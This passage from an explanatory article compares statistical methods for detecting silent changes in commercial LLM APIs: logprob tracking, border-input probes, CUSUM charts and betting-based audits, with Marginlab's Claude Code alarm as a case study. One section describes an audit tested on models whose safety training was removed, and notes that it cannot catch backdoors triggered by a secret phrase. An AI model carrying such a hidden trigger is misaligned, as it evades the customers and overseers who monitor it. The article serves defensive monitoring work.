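For example, three tokens may have average logprobs of −0.50, −1.20 and −2.50 in the baseline and −0.53, −1.15 and −2.54 later. The absolute differences are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.04, so the statistic is 0.04. If 2 of 1,000 shuffles give a statistic of at least 0.04, the p-value is 0.002.

The choice of prompt hardly matters. The researchers compared 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, and the longest did only about 1% better than the letter "x". The main restriction is access. Of 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 164 (23%) returned logprobs. Access can also worsen without notice. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

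### TinyChange

To measure how small a change each method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which creates 58 altered versions of a model. Some are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, each on a single conversation. Others have lost a share of their weights, from about 0.1% to all of them, or have random noise added to every weight. The team applied the benchmark to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 altered versions.

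They scored each method by its AUC. This is the probability that a comparison of an altered model with the original gives a larger test statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. A method that can't tell them apart has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always can has an AUC of 1. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being the detection rate plotted against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold.)

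The competing methods were Model Equality Testing and a test on 100 multiple-choice questions about abstract algebra. For the algebra test, the team compared accuracy on each question before and after, so gains on some questions could not cancel losses on others.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Tokens per test, input and output | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
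| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra test overlap widely, so the overall scores are weak evidence that logprob tracking detects more. The difference in cost is clear. The results for particular alterations are better evidence that logprob tracking is more sensitive. When the team removed weights from the models, logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with about 0.1% of them removed. The algebra test reached the same AUC at about 6%, and Model Equality Testing at half.

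The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. Based on the table's token counts, $0.14 a year pays for one request an hour. The test with the AUC of 0.915 compares ten replies with ten others, so collecting the ten new replies at that rate takes ten hours. Collecting ten new replies every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, and the costs of the other two methods would also rise tenfold.

An average AUC can hide large differences between alterations. A method that detected 83% of the altered versions perfectly and did no better than chance on the other 17% would also score 0.915. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional numbers, probably because the changes were so small. In the smallest model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and it took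 256 LoRA steps to move them as far as a single ordinary step. The team used the same very low learning rate for both. A provider using LoRA to change a product's behaviour would presumably train until the behaviour changed, which should be easier to detect.

### 37 suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months, though most endpoints were tracked for only part of that time. They sent "x" once an hour, compared each day's replies with the previous day's, and set a high threshold for reporting a change. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. The tracking periods add up to 42.8 years, so the rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

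Nobody outside the companies knows how many of these 37 changes were real. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 occurred at free endpoints and also appeared at the paid versions of the same models, so there were probably 35 separate events. But the high threshold must have excluded many small changes, and comparing neighbouring days would miss gradual ones.

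Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because the weights are public. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. The average rate would have produced about six, so OpenAI's endpoints were probably steadier than most, but their true rate could still be about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

### Two tokens in a tie

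Most endpoints don't return logprobs, so customers see only the output token. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, from a group that includes the developers of logprob tracking, describes a method for this case called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more next tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. Border inputs are the single-token counterpart of boundary items, and lowering the temperature makes them far more sensitive.

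Suppose two tokens have exactly the same raw score, so each comes out half the time. A change to the model then raises one score by 0.01. The right-hand column shows the effect of the same change when the first token was already ahead by 1:

| Temperature | First token's share after the change, from a tie | First token's share before and after, from a lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% | 73.11% and 73.30% |
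| 0.1 | 52.5% | 99.9955% and 99.9959% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 100% and 100% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 100% and 100% |

At temperature 1, a tester would need more than 300,000 replies to tell a token probability of 50.25% from 50%. At temperature 0.001, ten replies are enough, because the changed model almost always gives the same token all ten times, while the tied model would do so on average only once in 512 attempts.

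The signal-to-noise formula for boundary items, √(p(1 − p)) × Δ, explains the pattern, where p is now the first token's share and Δ the shift in its log-odds. Dividing the scores by a temperature T also divides the gap between them, so a shift of δ in the gap changes the log-odds by δ/T. The ratio becomes

√(p(1 − p)) × δ/T.

At a tie, p stays at 0.5 at every temperature, and the ratio is δ/(2T), which grows without limit as T approaches zero. If the first token leads by a gap g, p(1 − p) is roughly e^(−g/T) at low temperatures. This shrinks so fast that the ratio falls to zero even though 1/T grows. At low temperature, a tied input is therefore extremely sensitive to a small change, while an input with a clear favourite is almost useless for detecting one.

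The paper proves this for any number of tied tokens and for small changes to the weights in almost any direction. The exceptions are changes that raise or lower all the tied scores by the same amount.

The researchers found many exact ties, even though ties should be extremely rare among real numbers. They attribute the ties to the scores' limited precision and to variation between runs. At temperature 0, the probes may even depend on this variation, which also makes scores hard to compare. Software that always rounded the same way would presumably break every tie the same way, so no input would give two different answers.

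### Searching for border inputs

To find border inputs, the tester sends one-token prompts at temperature 0, three times each, and keeps any prompt that produces at least two different first tokens. If two tokens are equally likely, three draws produce both tokens 75% of the time, and two draws do so 50% of the time. If 1% of prompts are border inputs and the tester moves on as soon as two draws differ, finding one takes an average of 400 requests with up to two draws per prompt, 399 with up to three, and 456 with up to four. Two draws are therefore almost as good as three, and four are better than three only if more than 75% of prompts are border inputs.

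The researchers looked for border inputs at 131 inexpensive endpoints, which covered 78 models and 34 providers. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input at 73% of the endpoints. With 2,000 prompts and some extra effort on reasoning models, the share rose to 78%. The method could not work at two endpoints because the provider hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

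A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be one for a different model. If another provider serves the same model, the odds are 2.4 times as high as for other prompts, but the tester still has to repeat most of the search. The tester therefore needs a separate set of probes for each endpoint.

For monitoring, the researchers used five border inputs per endpoint, collecting 50 baseline replies to each input and three more in every later check. A healthy system with a two-way tie will give the same token three times in a row in one out of four checks, so a single prompt is poor evidence. If the ties are independent, this will happen on all five prompts in about one check in 1,000. The actual test statistic is the distance between each token's share of the baseline replies and its share of the new replies, averaged over the five prompts.

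This test had an AUC of 0.90 on altered versions of nine models from the TinyChange benchmark, and 0.87 on models with a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks of 15 requests each would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. This is comparable to the cost of ten logprob requests an hour, about $1.40 a year, rather than the $0.14 for one. Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 reached an AUC of 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year.

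The field trial began before the search on 131 endpoints and used 93 others. The researchers found border inputs at 53 of the 93 and checked them daily for 23 days. Hourly checks on these cheaper models would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, and finding the border inputs cost less than half a cent per endpoint.

Eight endpoints showed a lasting change. One change was Together AI's replacement of a Mistral model, which the company's changelog confirms. Two others involved the same DeepSeek model at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had announced that it was redirecting requests for this model to a newer version, so the other two companies may have done something similar. Eight changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate from logprob tracking. The two studies covered different endpoints and months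 and used different thresholds, so the higher rate does not show that providers have begun to make more changes.

After a change, a border input usually returns only one token. This triggers the alarm, but it also makes the input nearly useless for detecting the next small change, because one token is now much more likely than the others. The tester has to find new border inputs and record a new baseline. The old inputs are still worth keeping, because their ties should return if the provider undoes the change, which would be good evidence that the earlier system is back.

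Chauvin reports that many endpoints behave differently at a temperature of exactly 0 than at temperatures just above 0. He suspects that some providers' software has special rules for 0, but does not think these should cause such a jump, so the result remains unexplained. If he is right about the special rules, probes at temperature 0 may test code that never runs for customers who use other temperatures.

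### Fixed prompts and features of style

Other methods use the same prompts everywhere, so they don't need to search for probes. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe their monitoring system, which sends a fixed set of prompts to every endpoint, several times each, for a total of 800 requests. It converts the first token of each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token. To compare two sets of replies, it takes twice the average distance between vectors from different sets and subtracts the average distance within each set. Model Equality Testing makes the same kind of comparison, using matches instead of distances.

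The researchers tested the system on models they ran themselves and deliberately altered. They swapped in a model from another family, a newer version, other serving software and an 8-bit version, and the system detected each change at the next hourly check. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. They recorded no false alarms, but they had collected only a few checks before each alteration, so this result is weak evidence of how the system would behave over months.

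While monitoring commercial endpoints, the system flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. A month earlier, nearly every check of a Kimi model at another provider, DeepInfra, had triggered an alarm. The system takes a new baseline after each alarm, so an endpoint that kept switching between two kinds of server could keep triggering alarms even if the service as a whole hadn't changed.

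Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, also uses fixed prompts in four languages, such as a request for a random number between 1 and 100. Models return some numbers much more often than others, in patterns that differ from model to model. Using all 40 combinations of prompt and language, the method can check whether an endpoint serves the advertised model with an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that it wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepts the same share of impostors. These results come from telling 165 models apart, and the differences between models are much larger than the change made by a few steps of fine-tuning.

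The rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per prompt from the API, but according to *DiFR* (2025), it typically also needs 100 answers from a copy of the model on the tester's own machine, along with that copy's token probabilities. It therefore doesn't work for closed models.

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, measured features of style instead. They had five OpenAI models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and calculated the length, emotional tone, vocabulary and similar features of each text. For each feature, they compared two models with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For length, this test compares the share of each model's texts that are no longer than a given length, and takes the largest gap across all possible lengths.

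Length, emotional tone and the proportion of long words separated the models well, but the number of common verbs and a standard readability score sometimes did not. The team also mixed the output of two models in different proportions. Using a feature that measures how predictable a text is to the older model GPT-2, they could distinguish sets of 22,000 texts whose proportions differed by four percentage points, but not by one. This method gives results that people can interpret, such as "replies have become shorter and gloomier", which is more useful than a p-value. But 22,000 texts from the newest of the five models came to about 6 million tokens, which would cost about $75 at the output price in the earlier comparison, enough to pay for more than 30 years of hourly checks with B3IT.

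| Method | What the API must return | Replies per check | Length of reply | Setup for each endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 250 | 50 tokens | None |
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | 10 | 1 token | None |
| B3IT | Text | 15 | 1 token | Search, repeated after a change |
| Leshin and colleagues | Text | 800 | A few tokens | Only a limit on reply length |
| Dima and colleagues | Text | 8,800–22,000 | Whole texts | None |

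Logprob tracking is the obvious choice for customers who can get logprobs. For anyone else, B3IT is the cheapest option if border inputs are available; otherwise, fixed prompts are a reasonable alternative.

### Changes without harm, and harm without an alarm

None of these methods can show whether a change has made the system worse. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of systems with the difference in their accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The distance accounted for only 39% of the variation in that difference. In one pair, the distance was large even though both systems solved fewer than 10% of the problems. One wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

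Some alarms don't matter to users. At one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues tracked, the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. More sensitive probes raise more of these alarms. Both logprob tracking and B3IT can often detect a single training step on one conversation, a change that is unlikely to matter to any user.

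A tester can make alarms more relevant by comparing something users care about. Gao and colleagues point out that if the comparison records only whether each answer is right, their test becomes a test of accuracy. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the maximum mean discrepancy to the tools an agent chooses in set situations, so a change in wording does not count if the agent still chooses the same tools. Both versions discard information, so they will miss some changes that the full text or the logprobs would reveal.

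Chauvin and colleagues recommend using their method to trigger more thorough tests. A panel of 6,200 questions is enough to detect a one-point loss, but running it every day would take more than 2 million answers a year. Running it only after an alarm would mean less than one run a year on average at the rate they observed. The tester would still need a full run from before the change as a baseline.

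This arrangement works only if harmful changes set off the trigger, and some faults do not affect the first token. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens replies at busy times by making the model more likely to stop. They consider such cases rare and expect the vast majority of realistic API changes to show in the first token.

That seems plausible for changes to the weights, but less so for faults elsewhere in the system. The smaller context window that lowered gpt-oss-20b's score by seven points would not affect a one-letter prompt. The Codex bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence would rarely, if ever, have affected a one-token reply.

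Faults that affect only some requests are also harder to detect. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports that Anthropic's infrastructure bugs in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. If a fault hits 16% of probes at random, the average logprob moves only 16% as far as it would if the fault hit every probe, so the tester needs about 39 times as many requests to detect it with the same statistical power.

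In the spring of 2026, one-token probes sent through Claude Code itself might have detected the new line in its system prompt. But they would have missed the bug that discarded earlier reasoning, because each probe starts a new session.

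## Testing repeatedly without constant false alarms

The tests described so far compare one baseline with one repeat. A tester who monitors a system makes that comparison every day or every hour, and each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. At the 5% level, a daily test of a system that never changes will produce about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05), and the chance of at least one in the first two weeks is about 50%.

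A tester who watches several systems gets even more false alarms. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (2026) describes how small false-alarm rates add up when a team tests repeatedly over time and across many features, until people tire of the alerts. AI Stupid Level, for example, runs three detectors on each of 25 models. If each detector gave one false alarm a year on each model, there would be 75 a year, or more than one a week.

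For repeated tests, the average run length is more useful than the p-value. It is the average number of tests up to and including the first alarm. It should be long while the system is healthy, but at the 5% level it is only 20 tests. After a change it should be short, because it then measures the detection delay. With a given rule and a given number of questions, reducing false alarms also makes detection slower. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a whole year at 5%, a daily test would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 7,300. In the example below, a test with that rate would take two and a half years on average to detect a loss of four points.

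### Single scores and running totals

Suppose a tester runs 50 tasks a day, and the healthy system passes 58% of them on average. If the results are independent, the daily score has a standard deviation of 7 points. One day the system's pass rate drops four points to 54% and stays there. The tester will accept one false alarm a year.

The simplest rule is to set a fixed limit and raise an alarm whenever a day's score falls below it. Engineers call this a Shewhart chart, after Walter Shewhart, who introduced it for factory production in the 1920s. Allowing one false alarm a year puts the limit at 38.6%, which is 2.78 standard deviations below the healthy average. After the drop, a day's score has only a 1.4% chance of falling below that limit, so the alarm takes 73 days on average to go off. In one case out of ten, it takes more than five months.

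(These figures treat the score as continuous, but a score on 50 tasks moves in steps of two points. An alarm at 19 or fewer passes gives a false alarm every 291 days and a delay of 60 days. An alarm at 18 or fewer gives 712 and 126 days.)

The threshold is slow because it judges each day separately. Ten days in a row at 50% would be strong evidence of a decline, but none of them would set off the alarm. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence from successive days. If x_t is the score on day t, the running total is

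S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + (58 − x_t) − 2), with S_0 = 0.

Each day, the tester subtracts the score from 58, takes off an allowance of 2 points, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the tester resets it to zero. Scores of 58, 50, 56, 52 and 60 give totals of 0, 6, 6, 10 and 6. The allowance is usually half the drop that the tester most wants to detect.

While the system is healthy, the allowance lowers the total by 2 points a day on average, so the total keeps returning to zero. After a four-point drop, the total rises by 2 points a day on average. An alarm set at 43 points gives about one false alarm a year and detects the drop after about 19 days instead of 73.

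The threshold does much better if the tester applies it to weekly averages. With the same false-alarm rate of one a year, it detects a four-point drop that begins at the start of a week after about 24 days. But it can't give an alarm before the week is over, even if the system has collapsed. The CUSUM has no such waiting period:

| Lasting drop | Daily threshold | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 157 days | 53 days |
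| 4 points | 73 days | 19 days |
| 10 points | 11 days | 6 days |
| 20 points | 1.9 days | 2.8 days |

(The CUSUM delays come from a standard approximation for normally distributed scores.) The daily threshold detects very large drops slightly faster, because a single very low score is enough to trigger it. A tester can run both rules on the same scores, but the limits then have to be a little stricter to keep total false alarms at one a year.

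The first row also shows that if the healthy system passes 56% of the tasks but the tester has recorded a baseline of 58%, the CUSUM will give a false alarm every 53 days instead of once a year. A baseline from one week of this panel has a standard error of 2.6 points, so it will be at least two points too high about 22% of the time. Noise that persists for several days has a similar effect. If a busy week on the servers lowers every score by three points, the CUSUM adds up those losses just as it would a real decline in the model.

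### Sudden drops and slow slides

A slow decline is harder for both rules to detect at first because the early losses are tiny. If the system loses 0.1 points a day, the daily threshold takes about 60 days to raise an alarm, by which time the system has lost six points. The CUSUM takes about 40 days. Its advantage is smaller than for a sudden four-point drop because the loss stays below the two-point allowance for the first 20 days, and because the daily threshold becomes more likely to detect the loss as it grows.

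These figures assume a fixed baseline. AI Stupid Level instead compares each day's median score with the running mean of the scores, using a CUSUM-type method called the Page-Hinkley test. It adds up the daily shortfalls, after subtracting a tolerance of 0.01 from each. For coding and reasoning, it gives an alarm when the total has risen 0.30 above its lowest point. For tool use, the total has to stay above 0.50 for three daily runs in a row.

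If these constants refer to scores between 0 and 1, they correspond to 1 point and 30 points. With a fixed baseline and no noise, a lasting four-point drop would add 3 points a day to the total and set off the alarm on the tenth day. A running mean moves towards the new, lower scores, so each further day adds less. If the mean covers every day since the detector started, and the drop comes after 100 healthy days, the alarm comes after 11 days. If the drop comes after only ten healthy days, which is when the tracker activates its detectors, the total climbs to 24 points over the following month and then falls, so only noise could push it past 30. A new detector could therefore miss a four-point loss permanently, and a slow decline would be even harder to detect because the mean falls with the scores.

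The tracker's operators chose the constants by trying different values on past scores until ordinary fluctuations no longer caused alarms. This is sensible, provided those scores don't include an undetected decline.

AI Stupid Level uses a second detector to catch sudden drops. Every hour, it sends each of two fixed probes twice. It compares the last 6 and 24 hours with the previous week and raises an alarm when the score has fallen by at least 12 points with a p-value below 0.01. When the operators inserted 22 artificial drops from 100 to 50 into past data, the detector caught them all, with a median delay of four hours. This is good evidence that it can detect a collapse, but a 50-point drop is much easier to detect than a 12-point one.

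Some trackers demand that a bad result repeat itself. Nerf Bench, another public tracker, reports a change after two consecutive results outside 90–110% of the baseline. Requiring a second result prevents many false alarms, but how many depends on the noise, which a fixed percentage ignores. For a baseline of 58%, the band runs from 52.2% to 63.8%:

| Standard deviation of one result | Average number of tests before a false alarm |
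|---|---|
| 7 points (50 tasks) | 8.5 |
| 3 points | 370 |
| 2 points | 72,000 |

The same rule could therefore give a false alarm every week or almost never. The width of the band also depends on the baseline, since 10% is nine points for a system that scores 90% but only three for one that scores 30%. At a standard deviation of 3 points, the rule would take 17 tests to detect a lasting four-point drop, while a CUSUM that detects changes in both directions and has the same false-alarm rate would take about six. It would be better to set the band in standard deviations, measured with a rerun control, and to require both results to lie on the same side, because an unusually high score followed by an unusually low one is a sign of noise rather than a lasting change.

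### Betting against a healthy system

The control charts will eventually give a false alarm. Another family of tests limits the chance of ever giving one, however often the tester checks the results. With an ordinary p-value, repeated checking raises that chance. If a tester checks five times as the data accumulate and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%.

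These tests, which statisticians call anytime-valid, are easiest to understand as a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the system from the example has dropped from 58% to 54%. After each failed task, the gambler's money grows by a factor of 46/42, or about 1.095. After each passed task, it shrinks by a factor of 54/58, or about 0.931. If the system is healthy, the average factor is

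0.42 × 46/42 + 0.58 × 54/58 = 0.46 + 0.54 = 1,

so the game is fair and the gambler can't expect to make money. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of ever reaching $20 in such a game is at most 1 in 20. Otherwise, gamblers who stopped at $20 would make a profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. A tester who reports a change when the money reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, even after checking a million times.

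If the system has dropped to 54%, the money grows by about 0.33% per task. It reaches $20 after about 920 tasks, or 18 days, if the drop was there from the start.

The test takes much longer to detect a drop if the system starts out healthy. During 100 healthy days, the gambler's balance will typically fall to about a ten-millionth of a dollar. After the drop, it takes another 100 days to win that money back and 18 more to reach $20. The CUSUM avoids this problem by setting negative totals to zero, which is equivalent to topping the gambler's balance back up to $1 whenever it falls below that. Its alarm limit of 43 points corresponds to about $33. With unlimited top-ups, however, even an unlucky gambler will eventually reach $33. The CUSUM therefore reacts quickly to later changes but can only limit how often false alarms occur.

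### An audit that learns how to bet

The gambler in this example knew in advance what kind of decline to bet on. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, let a small neural network learn the bets. The tester sends a prompt to the original model and to the current one, and a scoring program rates a chosen behaviour in each answer, such as how toxic it is, from 0 to 1. The network then converts the two ratings into two numbers, each between −0.5 and 0.5. The betting factor for this prompt is

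(1 + number for the original − number for the current model) / e^ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the tester sets, or zero if any change should count. If the network gives 0.10 to the original answer and −0.05 to the current one, and ε is zero, the money grows by 15%. About 22 prompts in a row with this result would turn $1 into more than $20.

After each batch of prompts, the network trains on all the ratings so far to find the differences that would have won the most. The next bets are set before the next answers come in, which keeps the betting fair. If the two models behave identically, their expected numbers are equal, whatever the network has learned.

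The tolerance, ε, works like a fee on each bet. With ε = 0.0072, the gambler pays about 0.7% per prompt and makes money only if the two models differ by more than that on average. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average difference that any network of the permitted type could detect. The false-alarm guarantee covers every change with a distance of at most ε.

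In their first experiment, the researchers took Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and removed their safety training step by step, saving ten versions of each. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama in almost 80% of the trials. More heavily altered versions needed fewer prompts. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the test gave a false alarm in fewer than 5% of the trials. With only 24 trials per model, that is at most one false alarm for each, so the mathematical proof is a better reason to trust the false-alarm rate than this experiment.

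The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on five groups of harmless tasks, and all five versions became more toxic. One of them, trained partly on describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. When the tolerance was set to the difference that new sampling settings alone would cause (0.0038), the test detected all five versions every time within 4,000 prompts. The test detected a version less often as the tolerance rose towards that version's true distance from the original.

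For translation, they set the tolerance to the effect of adding a few examples to the prompt. This had raised Llama's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 0.168 to 0.177. They then replaced Llama with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297, and the test detected the switch in nearly all of the 32 trials after only 100 prompts. The result shows that the test works on another kind of score, but the switch was a large improvement, so it doesn't show that the test would quickly detect a small loss of quality. An alarm can also mean that the system has become either better or worse, so the tester has to compare the average scores afterwards.

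One difficulty in using the audit for baseline-and-repeat testing is that its guarantee requires a fresh pair of answers for each bet. If the tester stores one set of healthy answers and compares it with new answers to the same prompts every day, chance differences in the stored set will recur every day. The network can learn to bet on them, and the money may grow even though the system hasn't changed. The tester can avoid this by storing answers to many prompts and using each answer once, or by keeping the original model running, which is impossible for most customers of a closed model.

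The second difficulty is that most faults come after a long healthy period. With a tolerance of 0.0072, the fee alone would reduce $1 to less than a trillionth of a dollar after 4,000 healthy prompts. The tester would have to restart the test periodically, and each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm. Weekly restarts could cause up to 2.6 false alarms a year. Raising the limit from $20 to $1,040 would reduce that to at most one in 20 years, but the test would take longer to detect a fault.

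Richter and colleagues also say their test is not meant for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that activates only after a secret phrase. The test can find only differences that appear in responses to its prompts and that its scoring program can measure.

### Marginlab's alarm of January 2026

Marginlab's public tracker runs Claude Code every day on 50 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro (OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken). In late January 2026, the tracker showed a drop of about four points over the previous month and marked it as statistically significant. Thariq, a member of Anthropic's Claude Code team, replied on Hacker News that the company had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January.

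The dates don't fit well with the idea that the tracker caught the fault. Three bad days can lower a 30-day average by four points only if they average 40 points below normal. Claude Code's pass rate would have had to fall from a healthy 58% to 18%. The tracker's graph began on 8 January, so the average may have covered fewer days. If it covered 655 runs, for example, three days of 50 runs each would be 23% of the total, and the pass rate on those days would still have had to fall by 17 points, to about 41%.

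A fall of that size is possible, but it should have shown up clearly in the daily scores. A milder fault could explain part of the decline. If it lowered scores by ten points for three days, the average over 655 runs would drop by 2.3 points, and noise or something else would account for the rest. One user in the discussion had the impression that the trouble began before 26 January.

Whether there was a four-point decline to explain is also uncertain. According to the tracker's description of its method, Marginlab calculated 95% confidence intervals for the daily, weekly and monthly pass rates and reported a significant difference in any of them. A commenter objected that this seemed to allow for the noise in the new score but not for the noise in the baseline. The objection matters a great deal when the result is close to the limit. With a healthy pass rate of 58% and 655 independent runs,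 a fall to 54% gives these results:

| Runs in the baseline | Standard error of the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (baseline known exactly) | 1.9 points | 0.04 |
| 5,500 | 2.0 points | 0.05 |
| 655 | 2.7 points | 0.14 |

The baseline would have needed about 5,500 runs, or 110 days of testing, to keep the result below the 5% threshold. Pairing the results by task could have reduced the noise, but the method as described didn't do that.

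Testing three windows at once weakens the evidence further. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% on a given day then requires a p-value below 0.017, and no row of the table meets that threshold. Marginlab also repeated the tests every day. The daily window alone would produce at least one false alarm in about two-thirds of three-week periods. Monthly windows overlap almost completely from one day to the next, so repeating their test daily adds fewer false alarms, but still some.

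The alarm therefore justified collecting more data, but it was poor evidence of a month-long decline. A real fault did turn up, but that does not change this conclusion, because Claude Code is updated so frequently that some fault will often have occurred in the weeks before an alarm.

A co-author of the original SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks, five or ten times a day. Even five runs would produce 1,500 results a day and cost 30 times as much. With that many results, a daily threshold could detect a lasting four-point drop in less than two days on average, with one false alarm a year.

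*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a later article, reports that the tracker now displays the change needed for significance, which is 13.8 points for 50 tasks, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. Displaying these limits makes it harder to over-interpret a bad day, but the two smaller ones look slightly too low. If noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, a limit of 13.8 points for 50 tasks implies 5.2 for 350 and 2.6 for 1,400, before adding any error in the baseline.

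### A cheap alarm and a costlier confirmation

A tester can reduce false alarms by adding a second test, without making the first much less sensitive. The first test is cheap and runs all the time, while the second is expensive and runs only after the first raises an alarm. How strict each test has to be depends on how often real changes occur.

Using logprob tracking, Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. An hourly test runs about 8,800 times a year. If each run had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the test would give 88 false alarms a year (fewer separate ones if neighbouring tests share data), and about 99% of alarms would be false. Limiting false alarms to one in ten years requires a rate of about 1 in 90,000 runs. About 90% of alarms would then be real, if the test catches every change.

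This is why Chauvin's team used a much stricter threshold than the usual 5%. Every hour, they compared one day's replies with the previous day's, and they reported a change only when the distance was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above a fixed minimum.

If the statistic were normally distributed, a threshold of 4.2 standard deviations, rather than 12, would be enough for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 90,000. But the distance between two sets of logprobs can't be negative and may occasionally be very large, so the normal distribution is a poor guide. The standard deviation was also estimated from only 100 comparisons, which overlapped heavily. Without assumptions about the distribution's shape, a threshold of 12 standard deviations guarantees only a false-alarm rate below 1 in 145. The actual rate was probably far lower, but only a long rerun control could measure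 it. The researchers mention CUSUM as a possible improvement but had not tried it.

The first test can tolerate more false alarms if a second test checks each alarm. Suppose an hourly test has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which gives about nine false alarms a year. After each alarm, the tester runs a large panel with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The panel will confirm only about 0.09 false alarms a year, or one every 11 years. Running the panel ten times a year takes far fewer answers than running it daily. The paired test by Kübler and colleagues would suit this second stage because it also shows whether the system has become worse.

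The two false-alarm rates multiply only if the confirmation uses fresh answers. In the 50-task example, suppose a healthy system with a 58% baseline has a very unlucky day and sets off the alarm by passing only 19 tasks, or 38%. The tester then runs 50 more tasks. If the system scores its usual 58% on these, the combined score is 48%, still ten points below the baseline. A one-sided test at the 5% level would confirm about two-thirds of such false alarms if it used all 100 results, because they include the unlucky day, but about 5% if it used only the 50 new ones.

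The tester should also decide beforehand how large the confirmation test will be. NVIDIA's evaluation software can return "inconclusive" when there are too few paired results to detect a decline, and its documentation then advises running more problems or a larger benchmark. But if a tester keeps adding problems until the verdict is "worse", the false-alarm rate rises again, as it does with any repeated test. An anytime-valid test lets the tester keep adding problems without this increase in false alarms.

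Confirmation has to start quickly, because some faults don't last. Anthropic rolled back the harness fault of January 2026 after about two days. A tester who waited a week to confirm an alarm would have found a healthy system and might have dismissed the alarm as noise. If the confirmation finds nothing, the tester can conclude only that the system seems healthy now. The raw outputs from the day of the alarm may still show what happened.

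The right balance also depends on what an alarm leads to. AI Stupid Level runs a service that sends users' requests to different models, and by default it ranks models with an open alarm below the others for new requests. A false alarm there gives some users their second choice for a while. If an alarm instead leads a company to withdraw a product or publicly accuse a provider, it is well worth confirming the alarm first.

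### Narrowing down the cause

Once the second test has confirmed a decline, the tester can look for the cause by changing one part of the system at a time. Marginlab runs its tasks directly in Claude Code, so its score can fall because of the model, the harness or the servers. The tracker can therefore detect faults that users experience, but a single score doesn't show which part caused them.

Suppose the score in Claude Code has fallen by four points. The tester can run the same tasks in four ways:

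- If an older version of Claude Code scores four points higher with the same model, the new version of the harness is probably at fault.
- If the score recovers when the tester sets the reasoning effort explicitly, a changed default is the likely cause.
- Sending requests through the API with a fixed harness removes Claude Code's own prompt and tools. If the API score has fallen from its own baseline too, the fault probably lies in the model or the servers.
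- Some models are available from several cloud providers. If only one provider's copy has declined, its servers or settings are the likely cause.

Runs of the different versions should take place on the same days and in mixed order, so that a busy afternoon affects all versions equally. Comparing today's result for one version with last month's result for another would mix up the effect of the version with the effect of time.

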